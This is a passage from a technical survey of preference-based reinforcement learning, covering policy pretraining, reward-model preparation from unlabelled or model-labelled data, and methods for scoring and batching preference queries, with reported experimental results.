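An agent that seeks new states may still produce clips that a person cannot easily tell apart. Mu and colleagues therefore train the policy to perform a range of distinct skills before the first query. The policy receives a code $z$ that tells it which skill to perform, and its intrinsic reward is

$$r^{\text{int}} = \ln q(s \mid z) - \ln p(s),$$

where $q$ is a learned estimate of how likely skill $z$ is to lead to state $s$. The second term rewards rare states, as in PEBBLE. The first rewards states that are typical of the current skill, so the agent cannot earn much by wandering at random. Two clips made with different codes should then show recognisably different behaviour.

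The researchers tested the idea on Quadruped running, with a scripted teacher that answered at random when two attempts had similar returns. Over five runs, a policy that learned skills before the first query performed better than one with no preparation, under each of two rules for choosing queries. The comparison was only with an unprepared policy, so this test does not show that skills work better than PEBBLE's exploration.

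They also compared the full method with SURF, an extension of PEBBLE that gets more training data out of each answer. Average returns, with standard deviations, were:

| Answers | With skills | SURF |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 444 ± 39 | 404 ± 116 |
| 1,000 | 464 ± 37 | 438 ± 96 |
| 2,000 | 507 ± 19 | 488 ± 22 |
| 10,000 | 569 ± 197 | 468 ± 23 |

The method with skills had the higher average at every budget, but the differences are small compared with the variation between runs. If each figure averages five runs, as in the main experiments, the difference at 500 answers is smaller than its standard error. The method also chooses its queries differently from SURF, so the skills may not account for the whole difference.

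An agent can learn skills that are easy to tell apart but useless. *Human-Aligned Skill Discovery* (2025) points out that methods for discovering skills ignore the context in which the agent acts. Its method uses preferences while the agent is learning the skills, which reduces the need for a separate preparatory phase but requires the teacher to start answering queries earlier.

### Starting from a trained robot policy

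Many robots now learn a task from demonstrations, then refine how they do it using people's preferences. *FDPP* (Chen, Jha and colleagues, 2025) started with a diffusion policy, which produces a sequence of actions by gradually removing noise from random numbers. Such policies typically need 100 to 200 demonstrations per task. A person then compared 1,024 pairs of single states from the policy's behaviour, and the researchers trained the policy further on the reward learned from these comparisons.

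The policy can forget the original task, because the new reward covers only the new preference. Chen and colleagues countered this with a penalty that grows as the new policy's actions diverge from the old policy's. When the penalty was too weak, performance on a block-pushing task fell sharply. With a suitable penalty, the robot learned to avoid a forbidden area, but its success rate still fell from 98 to 90 per cent and it took about twice as many steps. When people preferred neater stacks in a block-stacking task, success rose from 88 per cent to 92 or 96, because neat stacks are also more stable. *FLoRA* (2025) reports similar forgetting when researchers adapt a trained reward model with only a few preferences.

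A competent starting policy does not guarantee that comparisons will be useful. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) started real robots from π0.5, a general-purpose robot policy with open weights. They gave it up to 148 demonstrations per task, and people then compared 239 to 325 pairs of complete attempts. Across four tasks, imitation alone succeeded 31 per cent of the time. Adding people's judgements of which attempt was better overall raised this to 33 per cent, and collecting several times as many judgements raised it to 34 per cent. With 20 trials per task, these differences are too small to distinguish from chance.

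Competent attempts can be hard to compare overall because each may be better in a different way. When the robot served toast, one attempt might pick up the toast unhygienically with the gripper, while another might use the spatula but drop the toast. Torne and colleagues therefore asked about several qualities of each pair, such as speed and hygiene, and trained the policy on all of them. Average success was 38 percentage points higher than with the next best method. In the toast task, people gave 1,477 answers about 295 pairs, so counting only the pairs underestimates the work. Overall comparisons were much more useful on a simulated task that required placing two objects in order, where 70 pairs raised success from 4 to 73 per cent.

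Other kinds of feedback can also refine a trained policy. In *How to Peel with a Knife*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained a robot arm on 50 to 200 recorded peeling strokes. An expert then graded the recordings, and training on those grades improved performance by up to 40 per cent, although the researchers ran only five trials per comparison. In *Progress-Guided Preference Generation for Aligning Generative Control Policies*, Luu, Ton and colleagues (2026) have a program, rather than a person, rank the robot's attempts at this stage by how far they progress along a few expert demonstrations. Their method resembles the automatic pairing of Ibarz and colleagues, but it can also rank one imperfect attempt above another.

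### Choosing a starting point

Demonstrations are the better choice when success requires a long sequence of correct actions and someone can perform it. Exploration suits tasks that nobody can easily demonstrate, such as moving an unfamiliar body, provided that extra steps are safe and easy to collect. The evidence for this division is indirect, because Ibarz and colleagues tested demonstrations on Atari games, while Lee and colleagues tested exploration on simulated robots. Starting from a suitable trained policy, if one exists, avoids most of the early waste, but people then have to judge between attempts that are all fairly good.

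How hard it is to record demonstrations depends heavily on the equipment. When Lin and colleagues tested steering the arm to peel a cucumber, all ten attempts with a desktop controller succeeded, but only two of ten did with a virtual-reality controller. A successful stroke with the desktop controller took 46 seconds, so recording 50 to 200 of them would take about 38 to 153 minutes. In 38 minutes, a person taking 7 seconds per answer could compare about 330 pairs of clips.

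Exploration in a simulator needs no human help, but on a physical robot it takes time and wears out parts. At ten actions per second, 10,000 steps take about 17 minutes. The robot spends that time trying to reach unusual positions, which would be dangerous if its arm were holding a knife.

The number of answers used is therefore a fair comparison only between methods that start from the same point. *UBP2* (2026) starts with no earlier experience or pretrained models, and describes this as a more realistic test of feedback efficiency. At the other extreme, *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) uses 2,000 answers after learning from previously collected exploratory data.

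When exploration fails, the clips show plenty of movement but little that matters for the task. The distance in PEBBLE's reward weights every number in the state equally, so a robot that flails its limbs can get as much reward as one that is learning to walk. The teacher will then judge many pairs to be ties or impossible to compare. Watching about 20 pairs before the first session takes only a few minutes and reveals the problem before it uses up the query budget.

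When demonstrations are poor, further answers eventually stop improving the agent. In Enduro, extra answers raised the score only when the agent had no demonstrations. Gradually removing the imitation penalty during training helped there, but it lowered scores in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the agent still needed the expert's guidance. A sudden collapse may instead mean that the demonstrations do not match what the agent sees. Ibarz and colleagues hid the game's score from the agent but hid it slightly differently in the demonstrations, which reduced results to zero in the games that relied most on demonstrations.

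## Preparing the reward model with data other than new answers

A new reward model starts with random weights, and when feedback is limited it may be trained on only 50 or 100 answers in a whole run, while the replay buffer fills with hundreds of thousands of unlabeled steps. Several methods also train the reward model on those steps, on data from other tasks or on labels from another model, so it has less to learn from the teacher's answers.

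### Labelling poor behaviour in advance

Random behaviour is nearly always bad, so a teacher does not have to confirm it. *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Muslimani and Taylor, 2024) introduces SDP, a method that relies on this fact.

1. A random policy collects 50,000 steps.
2. The program labels every step with the lowest reward the task allows, such as 0, and trains the reward model to predict it.
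3. The same steps go into the replay buffer. The agent then acts and learns for a short time, which changes its behaviour.
4. The teacher's first queries come only from this newer behaviour, so no answers go to the random steps.

The researchers added SDP to PEBBLE and to three extensions of it on nine simulated tasks, with a scripted teacher and five runs each. The agent learned significantly faster or ended significantly better with SDP in 23 of the 36 combinations of method and task, and it did not do significantly worse in any. SDP raised PEBBLE's average return on Walker from 174 to 490 with 100 answers, and its success rate on a hammering task from 10 to 66 per cent with 7,500 answers. The agents without SDP received the same random steps, so extra experience does not explain the gains.

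SDP also helped when people gave the answers. Seven participants taught agents to swing up a pendulum, using 40 answers, and twelve taught a similar task with a pole on a moving cart, using 48. Each person taught one agent with SDP and one with plain PEBBLE. On both tasks, SDP significantly improved final return or learning speed.

The reward model has to learn from real steps. When Muslimani and Taylor trained it to output 0 on random numbers instead, the agent ended up significantly worse. The steps must also come from a policy that performs poorly. SDP failed on Cheetah when the steps came from a fully trained policy, because the reward model learned to give good running a reward of 0. Data from a related task worked when it came from policies that scored 15 to 20 per cent of a trained policy's return.

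### Learning how the environment responds

The usual reward model has no information about what an action leads to. *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024) added that information with a method called REED. An encoder compresses the state and action into a short list of numbers. One output layer predicts the reward from this list, and another predicts the encoding of the next state. The replay buffer already records every next state, so every step provides a training example for the second prediction without further human answers. Actions with similar outcomes should then receive similar encodings, so an answer about one also helps the model predict the rewards of the others.

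This training can fail if the encoder turns every state into the same numbers, because its predictions of the next state are then always right but carry no information. The "distillation" version of REED, which only trains the predicted and actual encodings to match, often collapsed in this way on robot-arm tasks, where successive observations look much alike. The "contrastive" version, which is also trained to pick out the true next state from among others, was more robust.

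Metcalf and colleagues report that 50 answers with REED did as well as 500 with earlier methods on three locomotion tasks. Their averages over ten runs support a saving of roughly that size. On Quadruped, the better version of REED with 50 answers earned 0.65 of the return of an agent trained on the true reward, against 0.56 for PEBBLE with 500. It earned 0.66 against 0.74 on Walker and 0.70 against 0.86 on Cheetah, but neither shortfall is large compared with the variation between runs. The gains were much smaller on the arm tasks.

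Whether an extra training task helps depends on the task. When a task based on altered images replaced next-state prediction, the return on Walker with 50 answers was 5.6 per cent of the reference return, compared with 5.5 per cent for PEBBLE alone.

### Turning confident guesses into labels

A reward model that has seen some answers can predict others. Park, Seo and colleagues (2022), in *SURF*, draw unanswered pairs from the replay buffer and ask the reward model which clip would win. If its confidence exceeds a threshold $\tau$, the program stores the prediction as a pseudo-label and trains on it as though the teacher had answered:

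$$L = L_{\text{answers}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{pseudo-labels with confidence} > \tau}.$$

The weight $\lambda$ was 1 in the main experiments. For each answered pair, the program drew 10 unanswered pairs when the budget was large and 100 when it was below 1,000.

Suppose the reward model gives clip 1 a 0.97 chance of winning and the threshold is 0.95. The program then labels the pair (1, 0). The loss is $-\ln 0.97$, or about 0.03, and its gradient with respect to the gap between the two summed rewards also has size 0.03, so training widens the gap slightly. If the guess is right, the reward model becomes a little more confident in a correct prediction. The label contains no new information about the teacher, but many such labels make the model's predictions firmer and more consistent across the unanswered pairs.

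The guess could also be wrong. For example, a walking robot might dive forward in clip 1 when the early answers have taught the reward model only that faster is better. The teacher would prefer clip 2, and that answer would produce a loss of $-\ln 0.03$, or about 3.51. Its gradient would narrow the gap with a size of 0.97, enough to outweigh about 32 of the false labels. But the teacher may never see this pair, because disagreement sampling will skip it if all three ensemble members have learned the same mistake. Each new pair that contains a dive can then add another false label.

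A higher threshold admits fewer wrong labels, but no threshold excludes those the model is nearly certain about. If the model's probabilities are accurate, 3 in 100 labels at a confidence of 0.97 are wrong, compared with 1 in 100 at 0.99. On Walker with 100 answers, Park and colleagues found similar results for thresholds of 0.97, 0.99 and 0.999 but worse results for 0.95, a common choice in image classification. They used 0.99 or 0.999 in their main experiments, so the pair in the example would not have passed.

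SURF also makes extra training pairs from the real answers by cropping clips in time. It picks a length between 45 and 55 steps, cuts a piece of that length from each 60-step clip at a separate random starting point, and keeps the original answer. Both pieces need the same length because the Bradley-Terry model compares sums, and a longer piece would have more steps to add up. One answer can produce 1,441 different pairs, but they overlap heavily, so they are worth far less than 1,441 answers. A crop can also remove the fall or the success that decided the choice. QPA, a later method, uses a variant of this cropping.

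With 400 answers from a scripted teacher, SURF matched an agent trained on the true reward at opening a window. PEBBLE needed 2,500, but in separate, earlier experiments. Given the same number of answers, SURF outperformed PEBBLE on all six robot-arm tasks that Park and colleagues tried, with five runs each. On Walker with 100 answers, pseudo-labels and cropping each improved the agent, and using both worked best.

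### Checking rewards against the critic

Cross-entropy on the answers measures whether the reward model ranks clips correctly, but the policy learns from the critic's estimates of future return. *Meta-Reward-Net* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2022) also adjusts the reward model according to how well the critic predicts the teacher's answers. To make a prediction, the program takes the critic's value for the first state and action of each clip and puts these values into the Bradley-Terry formula in place of the summed rewards. Each update has three stages:

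1. The program copies the critic and trains the copy for one step on the current learned rewards.
2. It tests the copy on the stored answers, then traces the error back through that training step to find which changes in the rewards would have made the copy predict better.
3. It changes the reward model accordingly, discards the copy, and trains the real critic and policy on the new rewards.

The reward model also keeps its usual loss on the answers. The method needs no data beyond the answers and the replay buffer, but the critic's values are an imperfect measure of how good a clip is. The critic estimates the return the current policy would get from the clip's first step onwards, whereas the teacher saw what actually happened. If two clips begin with the same state and action and only one ends in a fall, the critic gives them equal values. Metcalf and colleagues also warn that the policy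 might bias the reward function it is trained to maximize.

They compared these methods at equal budgets, using a scripted teacher and ten runs per method. The scores are again shares of the return from training on the true reward, averaged over training.

| Task | Answers | PEBBLE | SURF | Meta-Reward-Net | REED, contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 50 | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
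| Walker | 500 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Quadruped | 50 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.83 | 0.31 |
| Quadruped | 500 | 0.56 | 0.80 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Cheetah | 50 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.70 |
| Cheetah | 500 | 0.86 | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| Pressing a button | 2,500 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.49 |
| Pressing a button | 10,000 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| Sweeping an object into a hole | 2,500 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
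| Sweeping an object into a hole | 10,000 | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.47 |

No method is best on every task, and the ranking of two methods can reverse from one study to another. On Quadruped with 500 answers, Meta-Reward-Net scored about twice as high as PEBBLE in Metcalf and colleagues' experiments, but in Muslimani and Taylor's its average return was 200, compared with 350 for PEBBLE. Metcalf and colleagues used disagreement sampling, while Muslimani and Taylor chose locomotion pairs at random and gave every method 50,000 random steps. A team considering one of these methods should test it against plain PEBBLE on its own task.

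### Starting from related tasks

A robot that has learned to open windows and drawers should need less teaching to open a door. Hejna and Sadigh (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, prepared the reward model on earlier tasks with meta-learning, which searches for starting weights that adapt quickly. If $\psi$ stands for the weights and $L_i$ for the loss on the answers from earlier task $i$, the program minimises

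$$\sum_i L_i\big(\psi - \alpha \nabla L_i(\psi)\big).$$

The expression in brackets is the result of one training step of size $\alpha$ on task $i$. The program therefore searches for weights from which one step on any task's answers gives a good reward model for that task, rather than weights that suit all the earlier tasks at once.

On a new task, the program goes back to these starting weights after every batch of answers and adapts them to all the answers so far. Continuing to train from the latest weights worked less well.

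Hejna and Sadigh prepared the reward model on ten robot-arm tasks and tested it on six others, with a scripted teacher and five runs. The budgets ranged from 200 answers for closing a window or a door to 2,500 for sweeping an object into a hole, a twentieth of the largest budgets they took from PEBBLE. The agent eventually performed as well as one trained on the true reward on every task except pressing a button. PEBBLE learned little with the reduced budgets.

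The budgets were small enough for people to supply the answers. One experienced user taught an agent to close a window with 64 answers, in a session of about 45 minutes that trained four policies at once. PEBBLE failed at the same task with 64 answers. The prepared reward model led the arm towards objects early on, which also made the clips easier to tell apart. In a simpler reaching task, four users gave 48 answers for each policy, and all four got a better agent with the prepared model. Performance with the prepared model began to fall when fewer than about 75 per cent of a user's answers agreed with the true reward.

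Data from earlier tasks can also bias the reward model toward behaviour the new task doesn't need. Trained on human answers, PEBBLE made some progress at closing a door, probably because slamming the arm into the door is enough, whereas the prepared model leaned toward grasping the handle first. Hejna and Sadigh expect a reward model trained from scratch to do better on a task very unlike the earlier ones.

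### Asking about imagined behaviour

A model of the environment can also carry over between tasks. Liu, Datta and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models*, first trained a network to predict the next state from the current state and action. To plan, their method, MoP-RL, uses the network to simulate many sequences of actions, keeps those with the highest predicted reward, and simulates new ones close to them. The teacher compares clips from the discarded sequences, which range from poor to good and which the robot never has to perform.

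The program can also use the learned model to generate labels. It imitates a few demonstrations inside the model, replacing some actions with random ones. Of two attempts, it labels the one with fewer random actions as better.

Every method in these experiments received the same number of answers, so the claimed saving is in environment steps. With 60 answers from a scripted teacher in a simple maze, MoP-RL reached the goal every time after 30 training attempts, or after 18 with the help of two demonstrations. PEBBLE needed 200. However, MoP-RL had already used 1,000 attempts to learn the dynamics, while PEBBLE had used 150 to explore. If both could reuse that preparation for new users, MoP-RL without demonstrations would match PEBBLE's total attempts at five users and need fewer only with more than five.

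In a version of the maze that the agent saw only as images, MoP-RL used fewer attempts than PEBBLE, even counting those used for preparation. With 1,000 answers and 2,800 attempts, MoP-RL succeeded 25 per cent of the time, or 69 per cent with ten demonstrations. PEBBLE never succeeded with 5,300 or more attempts.

### Labels from vision-language models

*VLP* (2025) trains a vision-language model specifically to compare two videos against an instruction such as "open the door". The model can label pairs for tasks and instructions that were not in its training data. General-purpose vision-language models are less dependable. In a preliminary test for *DAPPER* (2025), they were often overconfident when choosing between clips of a robot.

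Recent methods therefore divide the queries between a model and a more reliable teacher. Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL*, use a small model that scores how well each image matches the task description. The clip with the higher total wins, and the program compares that label with the reward model's own prediction. Let $p$ be the probability that the reward model gives to the clip the vision-language model chose. The measure of conflict is $-\ln p$, with two thresholds that the program or its designer sets. If they were 0.7 and 3, the program would:

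- accept the label when $p$ is above about 0.5;
- ask the teacher when $p$ is between about 0.05 and 0.5;
- reverse the label when $p$ is below about 0.05.

The teacher's answers then train both models. On simulated arm tasks, the method matched PEBBLE's performance with 50 to 80 per cent fewer answers, and with 75 to 90 per cent fewer in total when a model adapted to one task was transferred to a related one. The teacher may be a person or a larger vision-language model, so the savings are not necessarily in human time.

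Reversing labels has the same weakness as pseudo-labelling. If the reward model is confidently wrong, it reverses a correct label and trains on the mistake. In *Preference VLM*, filtering by the reward model's predictions amplified the errors when no human answers had corrected the labelling model. Once some human answers had corrected it, the labelling model needed 75 per cent fewer new answers on similar tasks.

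A team cannot infer from these savings how often the model agrees with people, so it should measure agreement on its own clips. If the model agrees with a person on 80 per cent of evenly balanced pairs and its errors are independent, each label carries about 0.28 bits, so three or four labels replace one perfect answer. More labels will not correct errors that the model repeats. For example, a model that cannot detect whether the gripper has closed will make the same mistake on every pair that depends on it.

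### Costs that a count of answers leaves out

Preparation that serves several tasks should be shared among them. If it takes $C$ hours of human time and serves $n$ new tasks, each needing $N$ answers of $s$ seconds, the human time per task is

$$\frac{C}{n} + \frac{N s}{3600}\ \text{hours}.$$

Hejna and Sadigh used 25 variations of each of ten tasks and 6,000 labelled pairs for each variation, or 1.5 million labels. At 4 seconds each, a person would need about 1,670 hours to supply them. The method saved 47,500 answers on the sweeping task, or about 53 hours. If people supplied the labels, it would take 32 such tasks to save as many answers as the preparation used, or 395 tasks like closing a window, which saved 3,800 answers.

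Labelling took no human time in the experiment because a program computed the labels from known reward functions, and scripted experts produced much of the behaviour. A laboratory with a large set of simulated tasks may already have such reward functions and experts, but a team that turned to preferences because it could not write reward functions probably doesn't.

Using unlabelled data also takes time. SDP's 50,000 random steps would take a physical robot 83 minutes at ten actions per second. SURF's 60-step clips are 20 per cent longer than the 50-step clips used for PEBBLE, which may add to a person's viewing time. For labels given by the model, the extra human time goes mainly into checking. At 7 seconds per pair, a person can judge 100 pairs in about 12 minutes. If the model agrees with the person on 80 per cent of them, that estimate of the agreement rate is accurate to within about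 8 percentage points. The sample should include pairs on which the model is confident, since no teacher will otherwise see those labels.

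## Scoring pairs of clips by how much an answer would teach

Once the policy and the reward model are prepared, the program needs a way to rank candidate pairs before anyone has answered them. The ideal score is the expected value of information, which is how much better the final policy would be, on average, for having the answer. Let $J_r(\pi)$ be the return of policy $\pi$ under reward function $r$. Let $\pi_0$ be the policy that the program would train on the answers so far, and $\pi_y$ the policy that it would train after also receiving answer $y$ to query $Q$. Then

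$$\text{EVOI}(Q) = \sum_y P(y \mid Q)\,\mathbb{E}_{r \mid y}\left[J_r(\pi_y)\right] - \mathbb{E}_r\left[J_r(\pi_0)\right],$$

where the expectations average over the reward functions that are still plausible.

Computing this score for one pair would mean training a separate policy for each possible answer. Choosing 100 queries from 1,000 candidates would take 2,000 training runs, even if ties were not allowed as answers. In PEBBLE, Lee and colleagues call the calculation intractable because it averages over everything the updated policy might do. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, Christiano and colleagues also describe choosing queries by this score as the ideal, but leave it to future work.

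Practical scores instead estimate how much an answer would reveal about the reward function, which can differ from how much it would help train the policy. Suppose a delivery robot works only on the ground floor, and two plausible reward functions differ only in how they value climbing stairs. A query about stairs could reveal which function is right, but the same policy is best under both, so the answer wouldn't help train the robot.

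### What a good choice can save

A reward function with one unknown number shows how large the saving can be. Suppose the reward for a clip is $w$ times its progress plus $1-w$ times its safety, and $w$ lies somewhere between 0 and 1. If clip 1 has $1-q$ more progress than clip 2 but $q$ less safety, its advantage is

$$w(1-q) - (1-w)q = w - q.$$

The teacher therefore prefers clip 1 exactly when $w$ is greater than $q$, so each query tests $w$ against one threshold. The program sets $q$ by choosing the clips.

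The best first query has $q = 0.5$, because either answer rules out half the range. If the teacher prefers clip 1, the next query has $q = 0.75$, and so on. Ten correct answers locate $w$ to within 1/1024. With random thresholds, $n$ answers leave an interval with an average width of $2/(n+2)$, so ten answers locate $w$ to within about 1/6 on average, and reaching 1/1024 takes about 2,000. At 4 seconds per answer, reaching 1/1024 takes 40 seconds by halving the range each time and over two hours with random thresholds.

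Mistakes reduce this advantage. If the teacher is wrong 10 per cent of the time, all ten answers are right in only 35 per cent of runs, and one early mistake permanently excludes the true value. At that error rate, each answer carries at most 0.53 bits, so even the best scheme needs about 19 answers to obtain 10 bits reliably. A neural reward model also has thousands of unknown weights instead of one, and the program can ask only about behaviour it has clips of.

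### Four scores from the same predictions

Most practical scores start from several plausible reward models, such as the members of an ensemble. Let $p_m$ be model $m$'s predicted probability that clip 1 wins, and let $\bar p$ be the average of $p_m$ over the $M$ models. As before, $H$ is the entropy of a single answer in bits.

| Score | Formula | High when |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | $H(\bar p)$ | the average prediction is close to a tie |
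| Disagreement | $\frac{1}{M}\sum_m (p_m-\bar p)^2$ | the models' predictions differ |
| Mutual information | $H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_m H(p_m)$ | the models make confident predictions that conflict |
| Volume removal | $\min(\bar p,\, 1-\bar p)$ | either answer would count against many reward functions |

Christiano and colleagues used disagreement, and Lee and colleagues added entropy, which they computed from a single reward model. Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues introduced volume removal in 2017, in work on robots. *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Bıyık and Sadigh, 2018) explains that an answer lowers the probability of each plausible reward function, and lowers it more if the function made that answer less likely. The volume is the total probability that remains before the program rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. An answer in favour of clip 1 removes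 $1-\bar p$ of the volume, and an answer in favour of clip 2 removes $\bar p$. The rule picks the pair for which the smaller of these two amounts is largest.

The scores can rank the same pairs very differently:

| Predictions of three models | Entropy | Disagreement | Mutual information | Volume removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.107 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
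| 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 | 1.00 | 0.027 | 0.08 | 0.50 |
| 0.01, 0.01, 0.3 | 0.49 | 0.019 | 0.14 | 0.11 |

Entropy and volume removal depend only on the average prediction, so each gives the first three pairs the same score. Bayes' rule shows why an answer teaches more in the second pair than in the first. Suppose each model is equally likely to be right at the start, which is 1.58 bits of uncertainty. If the teacher prefers clip 1 in the second pair, the program multiplies each model's probability by its prediction and rescales. The probabilities become 0.07, 0.33 and 0.60, and the uncertainty falls to 1.23 bits. The opposite answer swaps the first and last probabilities, so either way the program gains 0.35 bits, which is the mutual information. In the first pair, every model made both answers equally likely, so the probabilities stay at one third.

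An answer can reduce uncertainty about which reward function is right, but not the randomness in the teacher's choices. If two clips are equally good, even a thousand answers about them will split about evenly. Entropy includes both kinds of uncertainty, while mutual information subtracts the part due to the teacher's randomness and so measures how much an answer is expected to teach about the reward function.

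Disagreement and mutual information mostly favour the same pairs, but they rank the last two in opposite orders. In the last pair, a win for clip 1 is thirty times as likely under the third model as under the other two. That result has only an 11 per cent chance under the average prediction, but it would raise the third model's probability to 94 per cent.

All of these scores depend on how well the models represent what is still unknown. Three networks may predict 0.5 because the clips are equally good, or because none of the networks has learned anything about such clips. In the second case an answer would be useful, but disagreement and mutual information are both zero. Entropy would select the pair, but it would also select many pairs whose clips really are equally good.

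Any of these scores can replace disagreement in the 2017 loop, which draws about ten times as many random pairs as it needs and keeps the highest-scoring ones. For a session of 100 queries, with three models and clips of 50 steps, this takes 300,000 reward predictions, which require little computation with a small network. A high score does not guarantee a better agent, and in deep reinforcement learning, choosing queries by these scores often works little better than choosing them at random.

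### Favouring questions that people can answer

A pair of clips can split the plausible reward functions in half and still be useless if the person cannot tell the clips apart. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a household robot learning how fast its owner wants it to move, which could be anywhere from 0 to 10 metres per second. With volume removal, the robot may ask the owner to choose between 4.9 and 5.1, because that splits the range in the middle.

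Suppose the reward falls by 1 for every metre per second between the robot's speed and the owner's preferred speed, which is 3. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the owner picks 4.9 over 5.1 only 55 per cent of the time but picks 2 over 8 about 98 per cent of the time. Both queries have the maximum volume-removal score of 0.5 because they split the range of possible preferred speeds at 5. But averaged over all those speeds, the first query yields about 0.007 bits of mutual information and the second about 0.76, roughly a hundred times as much.

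Bıyık and colleagues also proved that volume removal has a more basic fault, because it gives the maximum score to a pair of identical clips. Every reward function gives either answer a probability of 0.5 for such a pair, so the answer teaches nothing. The method works in practice only because the search for good clips usually stops at a more useful pair. Mutual information gives identical clips a score of zero, the lowest possible, and takes no more computation than volume removal.

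In simulations with 100 random reward functions on each of four tasks, choosing queries by mutual information led to faster learning of the reward function than volume removal on every task. The simulated users also made fewer mistakes, particularly on the early queries. Bıyık and colleagues then asked 15 people about two simulated tasks and 12 people about a robot arm. Each person answered 15 queries from each method in random order, without knowing which method had produced them. People found the mutual-information queries significantly easier on all three tasks. On the simulated tasks, they also significantly preferred the behaviour learned from those queries. The comparison was only with volume removal, so it does not show how much people would gain from using mutual information instead of random pairs.

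The same score can handle an "about equal" button. Bıyık and colleagues assume that a person notices a difference only if it is large enough, and represent this with a number $\delta$:

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{\delta-(R_1-R_2)}}.$$

The formula for clip 2 swaps the two sums, and the remaining probability goes to the "about equal" button. With $\delta = 1$, people press this button 46 per cent of the time when the sums are equal and 10 per cent of the time when they differ by 3. In the simulations, adding the button consistently reduced wrong answers.

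A score in bits also gives a rule for when to stop asking. The designer assigns each query a penalty in bits, for example for the time it takes to answer. The program subtracts the penalty from the query's mutual information and stops when no remaining query scores above zero. Bıyık and colleagues proved that stopping there is optimal, because earlier answers can only reduce what a later one is expected to add. The proof assumes that the program has found the best available query, and in practice someone has to decide how many bits to subtract for each second of a person's time.

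### Choosing a whole batch

Recomputing the scores after every answer would get the most information from each query, but the teacher would have to wait for the reward model to update each time, and several people could not answer at once. Programs therefore usually select a batch of queries and collect all the answers before updating the model.

The pairs with the highest scores tend to resemble each other, so their answers give overlapping information. In the threshold example, the highest-scoring query has $q = 0.5$. Ten queries close to 0.5 locate $w$ only to within about a half, because they are nearly the same question. Ten evenly spaced thresholds narrow it to an interval of length 1/11. Asking ten queries one at a time narrows it to 1/1024, because each query can be chosen using the earlier answers, whereas a batch is chosen before any answers arrive.

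Finding the most informative batch exactly is impractical. Biyik, Anari and Sadigh (2024), in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, calculate that choosing the best 10 pairs out of 200 would mean evaluating about 22 quadrillion batches. They compare several shortcuts, including four from the 2018 paper. Each shortcut starts with 500,000 pairs and keeps the 200 with the highest individual scores. It describes each pair by how its two clips differ in features such as speed, and treats pairs with similar differences as similar questions.

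- Greedy selection takes the 10 highest scores and ignores similarity.
- Medoid selection sorts the 200 pairs into 10 clusters and takes the most central pair from each.
- Boundary medoid selection does the same but uses only pairs on the outer edge of the set, which are further apart.
- Successive elimination finds the two most similar pairs, discards the one with the lower score, and repeats this until 10 remain.
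- A determinantal point process gives each possible batch a weight that rises with the scores of its pairs and falls with their similarity.

For a batch of two pairs with scores $q_1$ and $q_2$ and similarity $s$ between 0 and 1, the last method's weight in its simplest form is

$$q_1^2\, q_2^2\, (1-s^2).$$

Suppose two pairs each score 0.35 bits but have a similarity of 0.95, while a third pair scores 0.20 bits and has a similarity of 0.1 to the first. The first two pairs together have a weight of 0.0015, and the first and third have a weight of 0.0049, so the program would choose the first and third. For larger batches, it repeatedly adds the pair that raises the weight most.

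Biyik and colleagues tested the methods on five simulated tasks, with 100 random reward functions each and a scripted teacher that made no mistakes. The determinantal point process learned the reward function fastest on four tasks, and successive elimination was fastest on the fifth, a spacecraft landing. Greedy selection, which simply keeps the highest-scoring pairs, came last overall. Every method that took similarity into account beat it on most tasks, so greedy selection probably wastes some answers.

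Batches also shortened the wait. Designing one query at a time took 36 to 146 seconds per query, while the batch methods took about 3 seconds. Part of this difference arose because the slower method designed new clips, while the batch methods chose from a ready-made pool. The teacher still waits about half a minute for each batch of 10 queries. In a test with 10 people, about 70 answers were enough for sensible driving in a simulator and about 100 for tossing an object into a basket.

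In deep reinforcement learning there is often no short list of features for measuring similarity. B-Pref instead joins all the states of both clips in a pair into one list of numbers and measures the distance between the lists for different pairs. Its coverage method ignores uncertainty and picks pairs one at a time so that every candidate is as close as possible to some chosen pair. A hybrid method first keeps the pairs with the highest entropy or disagreement and then applies coverage to those.

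This distance is a crude measure of whether two questions are alike. Swapping the left and right clips leaves the question unchanged but can make the two lists very different. The same movement can also look different if it starts a few steps later in the clip. Coverage may therefore choose pairs that differ in ways that don't matter to the teacher. It also takes longer to compute.

### Bayesian reward models

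Scoring requires a set of plausible reward functions, and three networks with different starting weights provide only a rough one. A Bayesian reward model instead assigns a probability to every reward function it can represent and updates these probabilities after each answer. The program usually cannot compute this distribution exactly, so it samples reward functions from it and uses them in place of the ensemble members.

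The simplest version gives each feature of a clip a weight. In the driving simulator, the features were distance from the centre of the lane, speed, heading and distance to the other car. The reward for a clip $\xi$ is $R(\xi) = w \cdot \phi(\xi)$, where $\phi(\xi)$ lists the features and $w$ lists the weights. After answer $y$, the program updates its beliefs with

$$p(w \mid y) \propto p(y \mid w)\, p(w),$$

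where $p(y \mid w)$ comes from the Bradley-Terry model or an approximation to it. Biyik and colleagues drew 1,000 samples of $w$ for each batch. They also limited the length of $w$ to 1, since doubling every weight leaves the order of the clips unchanged.

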